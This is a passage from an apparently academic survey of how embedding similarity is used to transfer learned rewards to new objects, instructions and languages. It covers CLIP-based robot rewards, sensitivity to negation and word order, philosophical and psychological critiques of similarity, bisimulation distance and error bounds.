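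Here too, the reward's success depended heavily on how the scene was rendered, which has nothing to do with kneeling. With the simulator's original colours and camera, kneeling succeeded in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%. The sentence and the encoder were the same in all three conditions.

Size mattered even more. Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents to kneel with four CLIP models and rated the results over two training runs each. The three smaller models led to success in 0% of episodes, and the largest one publicly available at the time led to 100%. They also compared each reward with human labels that marked pictures as kneeling or not. Their measure of disagreement was

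D = √(1 − ρ) / √2

where ρ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and the labels. D is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 when there is no correlation. It fell smoothly as the models grew, while the success rate jumped from nothing to everything between the two largest. Better agreement with labelled pictures therefore gave little warning of the size at which training would start to work. The goal-baseline correction reduced D most for the small models, and it did not rescue the three poses that had failed.

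The comparison of model sizes covers only one pose, and a single rater with a stake in the outcome judged all the humanoid results, although the team published its criteria and videos. Rocamonde and colleagues expected more capable models to overcome most of the failures, which the section on larger models examines. They also noted that a short sentence may leave out part of what the person wants, a problem that a better encoder would not fix.

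### Rewards from embeddings in 2026

Later work has tended to use these scores as one part of a reward. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, score a camera picture by

Φ(s) = 0.7 · cos(picture, goal sentence) − 0.3 · cos(picture, starting picture)

where each cosine compares CLIP embeddings. The second term plays a role similar to the baseline sentence in the humanoid study, but it uses a picture of the scene before the robot has done anything. The score rises as the scene comes to resemble the goal and as it stops resembling the start.

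A test of whether Φ follows progress used pictures from six successful runs of five simulated tasks, taken at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% of completion. The score should rise at each of the 18 steps from one picture to the next, and it did at 13. It rose at every step in only two of the six runs. The weakest results came from tasks with small objects. In one of these, the robot inserts a peg into a hole. The peg is about seven pixels long in the picture that CLIP receives, so all of it fits inside one of the square patches into which this version of CLIP divides a picture.

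The score rose between the first picture and the last in all six runs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty for resembling the starting picture is greatest at the start by definition. Any visible change reduces the penalty, even a harmful one such as the robot knocking the peg off the table.

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues compared this with a slower method in which a vision-language model writes a caption for each picture and a text encoder compares the caption with the goal. The best versions of that method were right at 12 of the 18 steps, one fewer than CLIP. The captions sometimes described progress that had not happened, such as a peg "partially inserted" when it was lying on the table. When the goal was phrased as a command, such as opening a drawer by pulling the handle, the captioning model tended to repeat the command even when the robot had not started. The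 matching wording then produced a high similarity score.

Finally, they added a reward based on Φ to hand-written rewards for simulated robots. A four-legged robot learned to walk to a target faster, and succeeded more often, than with the hand-written reward alone. This supports using Φ to supplement a hand-written reward, but leaves open whether an agent could learn these tasks from Φ alone.

Sentence similarity can also train a language model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, wanted to improve the Tibetan of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, without damaging its other abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a reference text word by word. They instead let the model write several answers, embedded each one, and rewarded it according to its cosine c with the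 reference:

R = 0 if c ≤ τ, and (c − τ) / (1 − τ) otherwise

The threshold τ is roughly the similarity the model reached after a short initial round of ordinary training. If τ were 0.5, an answer with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would receive a reward of 0.6. A translation with different words but the same meaning can receive as high a reward as one that copies the reference.

The encoder covered both Tibetan and Chinese and placed translations close together, so an answer that mixed the two languages could still score well on this reward. Without a further check, the model often produced such mixtures. The researchers added a second reward, based on the answer's script, which is 1 if the answer keeps to one language and 0 if it mixes them.

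The reward improved translation between Tibetan and Chinese. Average similarity to the reference rose from 0.56 to 0.72. That is the quantity the training rewarded, so the rise in BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, from 0.40 to 0.45 is the more independent evidence. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the data did better on both measures, and GPT-5.2, acting as judge, preferred its translations in 59.2% of comparisons against 33.5%. But it also did more damage to the model's Chinese reading comprehension. For headlines, where many different answers can be good, the judge preferred the model trained on similarity, by 51.2% to 35.1%. Rewarding similarity seems to help most when the exact wording is unimportant. (The section on what happens when an agent is trained on similarity covers agents rewarded for matching instructions in games.)

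### Word order

The meaning of many instructions depends on their exact wording. "Put the cup on the plate" and "put the plate on the cup" contain the same words but describe different results, and an encoder can distinguish them only if it is sensitive enough to word order.

Word order affects the embeddings that contextual encoders produce. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) shuffled texts and compared their embeddings before and after. With T5, an older language model, the cosine similarity between the two embeddings was 0.906 when blocks of eight words were shuffled and 0.729 when all the words were shuffled individually. Even the embedding of a completely shuffled text still pointed in broadly the same direction as the original.

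Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested whether word order affects sentence similarity as much in language models as it does for people. They started from 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and altered each in two ways. One version kept the meaning but used the passive ("the author was saved by the lawyer"), and the other swapped the roles ("the author saved the lawyer"). In the internal states of all four models tested (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon), the original was closer to the role-swapped version than to the passive. People who rated the similarity of 24 of these sets put the passive closer. None of the models had been trained to produce sentence embeddings, so the result may not carry over to encoders built for comparing texts.

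Deng (2026) ran that test in *Computation Over Geometry*, using pairs of sentences that share almost all their words. Some pairs are paraphrases, while others differ in meaning because their words are in a different order. Deng matched the overlap in the two groups, so counting shared words could not distinguish them. The measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings, and guessing gives 0.5. Typical search encoders scored between 0.55 and 0.65 on English. The best of the 19 encoders reached 0.70, and one with about seven billion parameters reached only 0.61.

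Language models did far better when they processed both sentences together. Deng placed the two in one text and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the end of it. For models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the AUC was between 0.90 and 0.96. When the same models processed each sentence separately, an equally simple classifier given both results performed close to chance.

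The difference arises because an encoder summarises each sentence without access to the one it will be compared with. It has a limited list of numbers to do this, and for most purposes the topic is more useful than which of two nouns came first. A model that takes both sentences as input can compare them word by word, but this is not enough if it was trained for a different purpose. Several models that search engines use to reorder results also take in both texts at once, yet they scored between 0.55 and 0.64, probably because they had learned to judge relevance.

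Deng also retrained three encoders on tens of thousands of such pairs. This made them more sensitive to word order, raising their AUC to between 0.87 and 0.93. But they became worse at recognising duplicate questions, and their correlation with human ratings of general similarity fell from nearly 0.9 to about 0.6.

### Negation

Negating an instruction with "do not" usually leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, while rewording it changes most of the sentence. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured the share of distinct words that two sentences have in common. This averaged about 0.72 between an instruction and its natural reversal, and about 0.06 between an instruction and a complete rewording with the same meaning. Any similarity measure that relies on shared words will therefore tend to rank the reversal above the rewording in similarity to the instruction.

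In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grant funding had a cosine of 0.96 with a version that added only the words "very well", and 0.98 with a version that negated it. Frias examined a working agent system's safety check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine falls below 0.60. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a cosine of 0.96. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test because the lowest cosine among them was 0.83.

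But encoders can respond to negation. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, the two best of nine encoder configurations scored the paraphrase higher between 79% and 90% of the time. Each comparison used only ten pairs of each kind, so the percentages are rough. They suggest that much of the apparent insensitivity to negation comes from comparing reversals that keep the wording with paraphrases that change it.

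This is only partly reassuring for align-and-score, because people do write reversals and paraphrases in this uneven way. Frias found that the best thresholds for pairs with many shared words and pairs with few differed by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the encoder and the task. A robot that matches descriptions with a single threshold will tend to make false matches among sentences that share most of their words and miss matches among those that share few.

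CLIP has a more severe form of the problem. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) ranked photographs by their similarity to "a X" and to "no X" for many kinds of object. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.94. For the query "no X", a photograph without the object outscored one with it only 11.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A cleaning robot rewarded for the similarity between its camera picture and "a table with no cups" would probably get more reward by leaving the cups there.

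They traced this to the text embedding. They split the embedding of a query such as "no cup" into a part in the direction of "a cup" and a remainder. In an invented example, "a cup" is (1, 0) and "no cup" is (0.95, 0.31), so the second number represents the negation. Suppose that, in the same two dimensions, a picture with a cup is (0.30, −0.10) and a picture without one is (0.20, 0.10). Their scores for "no cup" are then about 0.25 and 0.22. The second number lowers the first score and raises the second, but not by enough to change the order. If it counted five times as much, the scores would be 0.13 and 0.35.

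When Alshehri and colleagues tried this kind of amplification on the real embeddings, the proportion of correct comparisons rose from about 12% to 66%. Amplification did not help with "neither A nor B", where the remainder itself pointed the wrong way and CLIP gave the highest average score to photographs that contained both objects. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in encoders that place sounds and sentences in one space. These encoders placed a negated query at least as close to its opposite as to a paraphrase of itself.

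Retraining has had mixed success. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes text encoders on contrasting sentences written by a large language model, so that they separate statements such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". Alshehri and colleagues tested five retrained versions of CLIP, most of them built to handle negation, and none got more than 19.0% of the "no X" comparisons right.

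A simpler remedy takes the negation out of the embedding. Alshehri and colleagues used CLIP only to estimate the probability p that the object is present, then scored "no X" as 1 − p. This was right 88.7% of the time with no retraining. *SpaceVLM* (2025) also leaves the encoder unchanged. It uses a small language model to divide the sentence into what it affirms and what it denies, then computes a direction close to the first and away from the second. Both remedies need something other than the encoder to identify which words are negated. Alshehri and colleagues tested theirs only on queries about one or two objects.

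## Similar for what purpose? Surface and value-relevant similarity

An ideal image encoder would distinguish a left-facing dog from a right-facing one, and an ideal text encoder would distinguish "a cup" from "no cup". But neither could determine whether modelling clay belongs with a paintbrush, because that depends on what someone wants to use them for.

Value-relevant similarity is closeness in the features that determine how much a given person wants a state. Unlike surface similarity, it depends on the person's purpose as well as the two things being compared. Amin and colleagues include this purpose in their notation by writing K(s, s' | ω) instead of K(s, s'), where ω is the person's intent, the general purpose behind the demonstrations.

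A person can want two things equally even if they are not similar in the value-relevant sense. On the morning of an art class, someone may want both a paintbrush and a sandwich in their bag. If the school cancels the class, they will want only the sandwich. Different features made the two desirable, so a system that treated them as similar would have been right only by luck.

### Goodman's objection

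In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970), the philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked the idea that things can simply be similar, with nothing further specified. He criticized philosophers who used similarity to explain other things, such as why a picture represents its subject or why past experience justifies predictions.

Goodman shows that we can't measure how similar two things are by counting the properties they share. Suppose the world contained only a paintbrush, a toothbrush and a lump of clay, and that belonging to any group of these objects counted as a property. The paintbrush and the toothbrush would belong together to two groups, the pair and the full set of three. So would the paintbrush and the clay. In a world of n things, any two share exactly 2^(n−2) properties of this kind, so every pair comes out equally similar.

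Most of these properties seem contrived, but Goodman argues that counting only the important ones would not settle which things are similar, because importance varies with context and interests. Which suitcases at an airport are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A bystander may notice their size and colour, while the pilot cares mainly about their weight and the owner about where they are going.

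Demonstrations are ambiguous for the same reason. Goodman notes that someone told to "do that again" may reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the same dance movement. If a robot watches a person pack a paintbrush, doing the same could mean packing another brush, another art supply or another object from the same drawer.

It doesn't help to assume that new cases will resemble old ones. If several measurements lie on a straight line, a new point on that line resembles them, but so does a point far from it, because some curve passes through that point and all the earlier ones. Every pair in a group can also be similar without the whole group sharing any quality. Goodman imagines three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Any two have a colour in common, but no colour appears on all three.

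Saying how two things are similar removes the ambiguity but, according to Goodman, also makes the word "similar" superfluous. If we say a paintbrush and clay are similar in being art supplies, we are only saying that both are art supplies. A robot that could recognise art supplies would not need to compare the clay with a paintbrush to decide whether to pack it. It would still need the reward learned from the paintbrush to tell a good path to the bag from a bad one.

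### How people judge similarity

Psychologists have measured how similarity judgements change with context. Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represented each object by a set of features and proposed the formula

S(a, b) = θ · f(A ∩ B) − α · f(A − B) − β · f(B − A)

A and B are the feature sets of the objects a and b. The first term measures the features the objects share, the second those only a has, and the third those only b has. The function f gives more prominent features a higher value, and the weights θ, α and β can change with the task.

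Capital letters are a simple example if we treat their strokes as the features. Let f count strokes, with θ = 1 and α = β = 0.5. E and F share three strokes and differ in one, so their similarity is 2.5. E and I share one stroke and differ in three, so their similarity is −0.5.

When nobody states a purpose, features of this kind predict people's similarity judgements well. Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of 12 vehicles, while 40 others listed the vehicles' features. A score computed from the lists correlated at 0.87 with the average ratings.

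Other results are harder to reconcile with a fixed distance. People judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. The formula allows this if α is larger than β and people know more about China, but cosine similarity is the same in both directions. In another study, 67% of one group chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, while 70% of a second group chose the Germanys as the more different pair. Tversky concluded that people attend more to shared features when asked about similarity than when asked about difference. A single distance could not reproduce both majorities because it would have to make the Germanys both the closer and the more distant pair.

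Similarity judgments also depend on the other options available. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Poland and Hungary were both communist at the time, so the first set grouped naturally by political system, while the second grouped by geography. The shift for Austria was much larger than the average of 9 percentage points across all 20 sets of countries. The cosine between two embeddings, however, does not depend on the other options.

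Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, take Goodman's criticism seriously but argue that similarity changes in orderly ways. They cite a study in which people judged a snake and a raccoon much more similar when asked to think of them as pets than when given no context. In another study, novices sorted physics problems by their surface features, while experts sorted them by the principles needed to solve them. A five-year-old typically explains "a cloud is like a sponge" by saying that both are round and fluffy, while adults tend to answer that both hold water and give it back later.

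They also defend similarity against the objection that it is unnecessary. People usually compare things in many respects at once, and naming a single respect does not explain how they combine them. Similarity also helps when people don't know which properties matter. A hiker who meets an unfamiliar snake can be more cautious if it resembles a rattlesnake than if it resembles a harmless garter snake, without knowing which shared property makes a snake dangerous. A robot with an unfamiliar object and no stated purpose is in much the same position.

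On their account, the comparison itself helps determine which features people notice. They borrow an example in which several aunts look at a newborn nephew, and each sees a resemblance to a different ancestor. The same face seems to have different features depending on the face it is compared with. Align-and-score with a standard encoder reverses this order, because the encoder fixes each object's features before any comparison.

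### Categories that serve a goal

Properties tend to occur in clusters. An animal with feathers probably flies and builds nests, and is unlikely to have gills. Everyday categories such as birds follow these clusters. In *Ad hoc categories*, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1983) studied categories that cut across them and that people often make up on the spot to achieve a goal. One of his examples is things to take from a burning home, which could include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. The dog has much more in common with mammals outside the category than with the stereo.

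Encoders learn largely from which properties and words occur together, so an encoder trained on photographs and captions will probably place the dog near other animals, whether or not the house is on fire.

The entry on ad hoc categories in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that their members seem unrelated until a goal brings out what they share. In an ordinary category, people find members more typical the more they resemble the others on average, which is why a dog is a more typical mammal than a dolphin. The most typical members of an ad hoc category, such as foods to eat on a diet, are instead those closest to an ideal, such as having no calories, even though few foods reach it. Align-and-score looks for the nearest training object, which is a reasonable way to recognise a mammal but can miss the best new diet food if that food looks unlike anything the person has chosen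 before.

Categories of this kind can acquire names if people use them often. The encyclopedia gives "food" and "payment" as examples, and "art supplies" is probably another. A text encoder can learn from such a name that clay and paintbrushes go together, but it has no common name to learn from for "things to take out of the car before the dog gets in". In *Categorization*, another entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Gary Lupyan (2026) relates the recent interest in goals to William James's 1890 view that the essence of a category is whichever properties matter most for one's current purposes.

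People do not always categorize even ordinary objects by similarity. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment by Lance Rips, who asked people to imagine an object three inches across. They judged it more similar to a quarter, a US coin about an inch wide, than to a pizza, but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because pizzas vary in size and quarters do not.

Medin and colleagues object that Rips considered only physical resemblance, although people also compare things in more abstract ways. A broader notion of similarity might narrow the gap, but an image encoder's similarity is close to the physical kind Rips considered.

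### One measure, two purposes

Amin and colleagues argue against relying on any fixed measure of similarity because similarity depends on the person's purpose. If the intent is "pack art supplies", modelling clay and a sketchbook should match the paintbrush. If the intent is "set aside painting supplies", watercolours and an easel should match it, but the clay and the sketchbook should not. The objects, their photographs and their descriptions are the same in both cases, so a fixed measure gives the clay the same score in both. With a fixed threshold, it will therefore misclassify the clay in one of them.

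Changing the threshold instead might work for these two purposes, because all painting supplies are art supplies. Suppose a measure placed watercolours closest to the paintbrush, clay further away and car keys furthest. A strict threshold would then pick out the painting supplies and a looser one would pick out the art supplies, but somebody would have to know the purpose to choose the right threshold.

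This solution fails when neither group contains the other. Amin and colleagues mention a metal paintbrush, a wooden pencil and a screwdriver, which a person could group as art supplies or as metal objects. Suppose the person has demonstrated with the metal paintbrush. If the purpose is to pack art supplies, the pencil must score above the threshold and the screwdriver below it, so

K(paintbrush, pencil) > K(paintbrush, screwdriver)

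If the purpose is to pack metal objects, the order must be reversed:

K(paintbrush, screwdriver) > K(paintbrush, pencil)

No fixed measure satisfies both inequalities, however good the encoder is. This argument doesn't apply to a measure that also takes the purpose as an input, and it doesn't show how often purposes conflict in practice. A robot that only packs art supplies could use one fixed measure, if someone chose it for that job.

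Amin and colleagues also tested how much a better threshold could help when the purpose stays the same. For image similarity and for text similarity, they chose the threshold that gave the best results on the test objects, which required knowing the correct answers in advance. The test included objects with misleading names, objects with misleading looks, and sets that people could group in more than one way. Even with the best thresholds, a measure that worked on one type of misleading object tended to fail on another.

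### Reweighting the features

Another reply is to keep the encoder but change how much each feature counts. Tversky's model allows for this. For example, someone asked how similar two countries are politically can give every non-political feature a weight of zero.

In the invented example from the first section, the features were a long handle, bristles and use in art, and the toothbrush matched the paintbrush better than the clay did, by 0.82 to 0.58. Now multiply every object's entry for art by three. The paintbrush becomes (1, 1, 3), the toothbrush stays at (1, 1, 0) and the clay becomes (0, 0, 3). The new similarities are

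toothbrush: 2 / (√11 · √2) ≈ 0.43

clay: 9 / (√11 · 3) ≈ 0.90

With the same threshold of 0.7, the robot now packs the clay and leaves the toothbrush. The original vectors already contained the information needed, but the handle and bristles outweighed it. The clay ranks above the toothbrush once the weight on art exceeds √2 (about 1.41).

This answers the complaint that embeddings lack the relevant information, at least in this example. It does not remove the need to know the purpose, because other weights suit other purposes:

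| Weights | Toothbrush | Clay | A purpose they suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art counts three times | 0.43 | 0.90 | Packing for an art class |
| Bristles count three times | 0.95 | 0.30 | Collecting brushes to wash |

A demonstration with the paintbrush doesn't show which of these rows is right, because the paintbrush has all three features and packing it is equally good evidence for each. More information about what the person wants would help, such as seeing them also pack a sketchbook, which has neither a handle nor bristles, or deliberately leave a toothbrush behind. The weights could also come from an inferred purpose or from asking the person what counts as similar, which later sections examine.

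Reweighting also works only if the list includes a suitable feature. On the three features in the example, a set of watercolours and a lump of clay are both (0, 0, 1), so someone who wants only painting supplies would need a fourth feature for use in painting. *On the similarity of features*, a critique of Tversky's model, argues that this problem is general because people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can write a complete list in advance and independently of context.

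Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, so some combination of them is more likely to separate watercolours from clay. But more entries also mean more possible weightings, and finding the right one usually takes more evidence from the person.

### Why look-alikes can differ in value

Reweighting can fix only some false matches. To find out whether it could fix a particular one, an engineer could show the robot's observations to a careful person and explain the purpose. If the person can sort the objects correctly, the observations contain the relevant difference and the measure gives it too little weight. Otherwise, the difference is missing from the observations and reweighting won't help. If two people know everything about the objects but still want different things done with them, the relevant difference is between the people rather than the objects.

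Suppose someone has shown a robot how to store a diamond ring in a drawer for valuables, and the robot then encounters a paper ring. Amin and colleagues report that image and text similarity both placed the paper ring close to the diamond ring, and placed a laptop and a tablet far from it. (The caption of their plot describes the opposite arrangement.) The difference between paper and metal or stone is usually visible in a camera image, and a description that includes the word "paper" records it too, but the similarity measures give it too little weight. Reweighting can therefore repair the match, and so can training a reward on top of the embedding with a few examples of worthless rings. An encoder that represents materials more distinctly may also help.

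**Some value-relevant differences are missing from the observation.** Suppose a sterile scalpel and a non-sterile one look exactly alike. Any encoder that gets the same picture of both will produce the same embedding, so their cosine similarity is 1 regardless of the encoder's size or weights. Goodman gives a similar example with three glasses. Two contain colourless liquids and the third a bright red one, so the colourless pair look most alike. But one of the pair holds water and the other hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with vegetable dye, which makes it the right match for the plain water if someone is thirsty.

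Fixing this requires another observation, such as a sterilisation record or an indicator strip that changes colour in the steriliser. Without one, the system should not give an unchecked scalpel the full reward of the scalpel it matches. Suppose using a sterile scalpel is worth 1, using an unsterile one is worth −50, and 95% of the scalpels on the tray are sterile. The expected value of using an unchecked scalpel is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55, but align-and-score would match it to a sterile scalpel and give it a reward of 1.

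Whether two situations count as similar can depend on the person and the occasion. Suppose a robot knows exactly how much coffee each mug contains. One owner wants every mug kept away from the laptop, because even an empty one may have a few drops left in it. Another objects only to full mugs. A full and an empty mug beside the laptop are nearly equivalent to the first owner but very different to the second. The same person's wishes can also change from day to day, as in Bobu and colleagues' example of the coffee and the espresso.

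The reward, or the similarity measure, has to depend on the person and the occasion, and the evidence has to come from that person. More information about the mugs would not settle which owner's view the robot should follow. Pooling demonstrations from both owners could produce a compromise that suits neither.

These causes can occur together. A robot looking at an opaque mug from the side cannot see inside it, so it may not know whether the mug is full or whether the owner would mind.

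### Bisimulation distance

Reinforcement learning has an exact measure that comes close to value-relevant similarity. Under bisimulation distance, two states are close if the same actions earn similar rewards in both and lead to next states that are also close:

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s, a) gives the probabilities of the possible next states. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later differences count for less. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one set of next-state probabilities into the other. If each action has only one possible result, W is the distance between the two next states.

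The definition has d on both sides because W uses d to measure the distance between next states. To compute d, one can start with a distance of zero between all states and apply the formula repeatedly until the distances converge.

Suppose a robot can either pack an object or leave it, and the task then ends. For someone who wants art supplies, packing the paintbrush or the clay earns 1, while packing the toothbrush or leaving any object earns 0. The clay's distance from the paintbrush is then 0, and the toothbrush's is 1. If the person wants only painting supplies, packing the clay earns 0, and its distance from the paintbrush rises to 1. The distance depends on what the person wants, and the handles and bristles that the two brushes share don't affect it.

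The bisimulation distance between two states is also an upper limit on how much the best total discounted rewards achievable from them can differ. This distance is not quite the same as value-relevant similarity, because it would treat the paintbrush and the sandwich as identical if the person wanted both equally.

Researchers have used such distances to train encoders that ignore irrelevant parts of a scene. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Task-relevant Representations for Generalization via Characteristic Functions of Reward Sequence Distributions*, studied agents that perform the same task in front of different backgrounds. They object that bisimulation methods also learn from how one image changes to the next. These changes depend partly on the background, so the encoder can end up encoding information about it.

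Their own method, CRESP, learns only from rewards. It regards two pictures as equivalent if any given sequence of actions would produce the same rewards, with the same probabilities, from both. Training can only look a limited number of steps ahead, T. Yang and colleagues prove that an encoder that captures the rewards for those T steps perfectly costs the agent at most

2γ^T · r / (1 − γ)

in total discounted reward, where r is a limit on the size of each reward. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, looking 50 steps ahead reduces this maximum loss to about 0.10. In simulated control tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds, CRESP did better than several earlier methods on most tasks.

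CRESP can rely on rewards because the agent receives them throughout training and the task stays the same when the background changes. Transfer to a new object is harder because computing the bisimulation distance between the paintbrush and the clay requires the reward for packing the clay, which align-and-score is meant to provide.

Borrowing the reward from a match does not solve this. If the system matches the clay to the paintbrush, it gives both a reward of 1. If it matches the clay to a distractor instead, it gives both a reward of 0. It finds a distance of 0 between the matched objects in both cases, so either match appears correct.

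Goodman made the general point that similarity, when examined closely, tends either to disappear or to need explaining by the very thing it was supposed to explain. Surface similarity avoids this circularity because engineers can compute it without knowing any reward for the clay. It can provide a match where bisimulation distance cannot, but that match is useful only to the extent that how things look corresponds to what the person wants.

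## The argument for relying on similarity, premise by premise

The strongest argument for matching objects by surface similarity has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a person wants changes gradually across the embedding, so states with similar embeddings have similar value to that person.
2. Test states lie near training states.
3. As encoders improve, they come to organise the world as people do.
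4. Therefore, a test state can share the reward of a nearby training state.

The method is also practical. Amin and colleagues point out that collecting new data in every environment can burden users. Matching needs no new demonstrations or labels, and the learned reward needs no retraining. Engineers can later switch to a better encoder without refitting the reward, because the reward scores only training states. A person can also check "clay treated as paintbrush" more easily than a bare score of 0.6.

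### An error bound

The argument can be made exact. Write R for the learned reward, R* for the reward that captures what the person really wants, and d(s, s') = 1 − K(s, s') for the distance between two states. Suppose there is a number L such that, for every pair of states,

|R*(s) − R*(s')| ≤ L · d(s, s')

R* is then L-Lipschitz in this distance, which means the value the person places on two states can differ by at most L times the distance between them. If L is 1, states 0.2 apart can differ in value by at most 0.2.

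Align-and-score gives the test state s' the learned reward of its match s. The error is R(s) − R*(s'), which splits into two parts:

R(s) − R*(s') = [R(s) − R*(s)] + [R*(s) − R*(s')]

The first bracket is the learned reward's error at the match. The Lipschitz condition limits the size of the second, so

|R(s) − R*(s')| ≤ |R(s) − R*(s)| + L · d(s, s')

If the learned reward is off by 0.05 for the paintbrush, the new object is at a distance of 0.2, and L is 1, then the error for the new object is at most 0.25. Often the robot only needs to rank its options correctly. If the error on each of two options is at most 0.25 and their scores differ by more than 0.5, the person prefers the higher-scoring one.

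L is small when what the person wants changes gradually, and d is small when there are training states nearby. Neither condition reduces the learned reward's error at the matched training state, which the three premises do not mention. If the learned reward encodes "avoid laptops" instead of "keep liquids away from electronics", matching extends that mistake to every object matched to a laptop.

L and d are also meaningful only together, because halving every distance doubles L and leaves their product unchanged. If an encoder gave every picture the same embedding, all test states would be at distance zero from the training states, but no finite L would work unless the person valued everything equally.

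### One pair of look-alikes

L has to be large enough for every pair of states, so one pair of look-alikes with different values can determine it. The table uses the paintbrush and toothbrush from the first section's invented example, the two rings with an invented cosine of 0.95, and the two scalpels that look exactly alike.

| Pair | Cosine | Distance | Difference in value | Smallest possible L |
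|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintbrush and toothbrush | 0.816 | 0.184 | 1 | 5.4 |
| Diamond ring and paper ring | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 20 |
| Sterile and unsterile scalpel | 1.00 | 0 | 51 | None |

The clay is 0.42 from the paintbrush, so with an L of 5.4 the bound allows an error of 5.4 × 0.42, or about 2.3, on the clay, even if the learned reward is perfect for the paintbrush. Rewards in that example lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative. With an L of 20, keeping the second term below 0.1 would require a cosine above 0.995. There is no bound for the scalpels.

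A defender of matching can reply that this is a worst case. Suppose a robot encounters 100 new objects. For 95 of them, the object's value differs from its match's by at most 0.2, and the other five are look-alikes whose values differ by 1. The average error from matching is then at most 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24, even though the worst-case bound is useless. This reply replaces the first premise with a weaker one, that what people want *usually* changes gradually. The weaker premise may be enough for packing a bag, where mistakes do little harm, but it is not enough for surgical instruments. It also assumes that the robot encounters objects at random instead of searching for those with high scores, an assumption the next section examines.

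Cosine distance causes another difficulty when states vary continuously, as camera images do when an arm moves. Two embeddings 60 degrees apart are at a distance of 0.5, so an L of 1 allows their rewards to differ by 0.5. But if there are states every 6 degrees between them, each step covers a distance of only 0.0055, and the ten steps allow a total difference of 0.055. With a hundred equal steps, the allowed difference falls to 0.0055. It shrinks to zero on a continuous path, so only a constant reward satisfies the condition. This problem does not affect a short list of separate objects, and using the angle or the straight-line distance instead avoids it.

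### The bound in the GIFT paper

An appendix to *GIFT* contains a bound that looks similar but measures something else. Amin and colleagues assume that the learned reward, not the person's, is L-Lipschitz in 1 − K, where K is similarity given the inferred intent. They conclude that

|R(matched trajectory) − R(raw trajectory)| ≤ L · Σ (1 − K(match, test state))

The sum runs over the steps of the trajectory. The raw trajectory still contains the unfamiliar object, so the left side compares the score after matching with the score the learned reward would have given without matching. But this raw score may be arbitrary, which was the reason for matching.

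Suppose that, before matching, the learned reward happens to give clay 0.2 and a toothbrush 1. The system then matches both to the paintbrush, which scores 1. The gap between the scores before and after matching is 0.8 for the clay, which the person wants, and 0 for the toothbrush, which the person does not want. A small gap is therefore no evidence that the match was right.

Engineers can at least test this assumption, because they can evaluate the learned reward on any pair of states, which they cannot do with R*. But if the assumption holds with a small L, close matches barely change the scores, so the robot could have used the raw reward. A close match can change the score a lot only if L is large.

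The kernel K in the experiments also takes only two values, 1 when the language model matches an object to a training object and 0 when it classifies the object as a distractor. For a match, 1 − K is zero, so the assumption requires the learned reward to give raw clay and the paintbrush the same score. Training does not ensure this. For a distractor, each step adds L to the bound, so the bound for a 60-step trajectory is 60L.

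Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel is binary and offer the bound as intuition. They suggest that a continuous measure, such as embedding similarity or a language model's confidence, could satisfy the assumption. A continuous measure can allow a finite L, but it does not make L small, as the rings show.

### Distance to the nearest training state

The premise that test states lie near training states is the easiest to check. The system can compute the distance to the best match before it acts, without knowing what the person wants, and ask for help if the distance is too large. Amin and colleagues list this as future work, since their system does not yet abstain when uncertain.

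Their own test objects show how the premise can fail. Modelling clay and a tablet with a stylus both count as art supplies, but they were far from the paintbrush in image and text similarity. A strict limit on distance would tighten the error bound for the objects that remain, but the robot would then have no reward to assign to the clay.

More demonstrations would bring the training states closer to new ones, but the number needed can grow quickly with the number of features. If ten examples cover the range of one feature, covering every combination of three independent features takes 1,000, and six features take a million. Real objects have only a small fraction of these combinations because features tend to occur together, but demonstrations are most likely to miss the unusual ones.

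### Human-like similarity and human values

The premise about better encoders supports the conclusion only if judging similarity as people do helps a system learn what people want. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or asking a police officer for directions.

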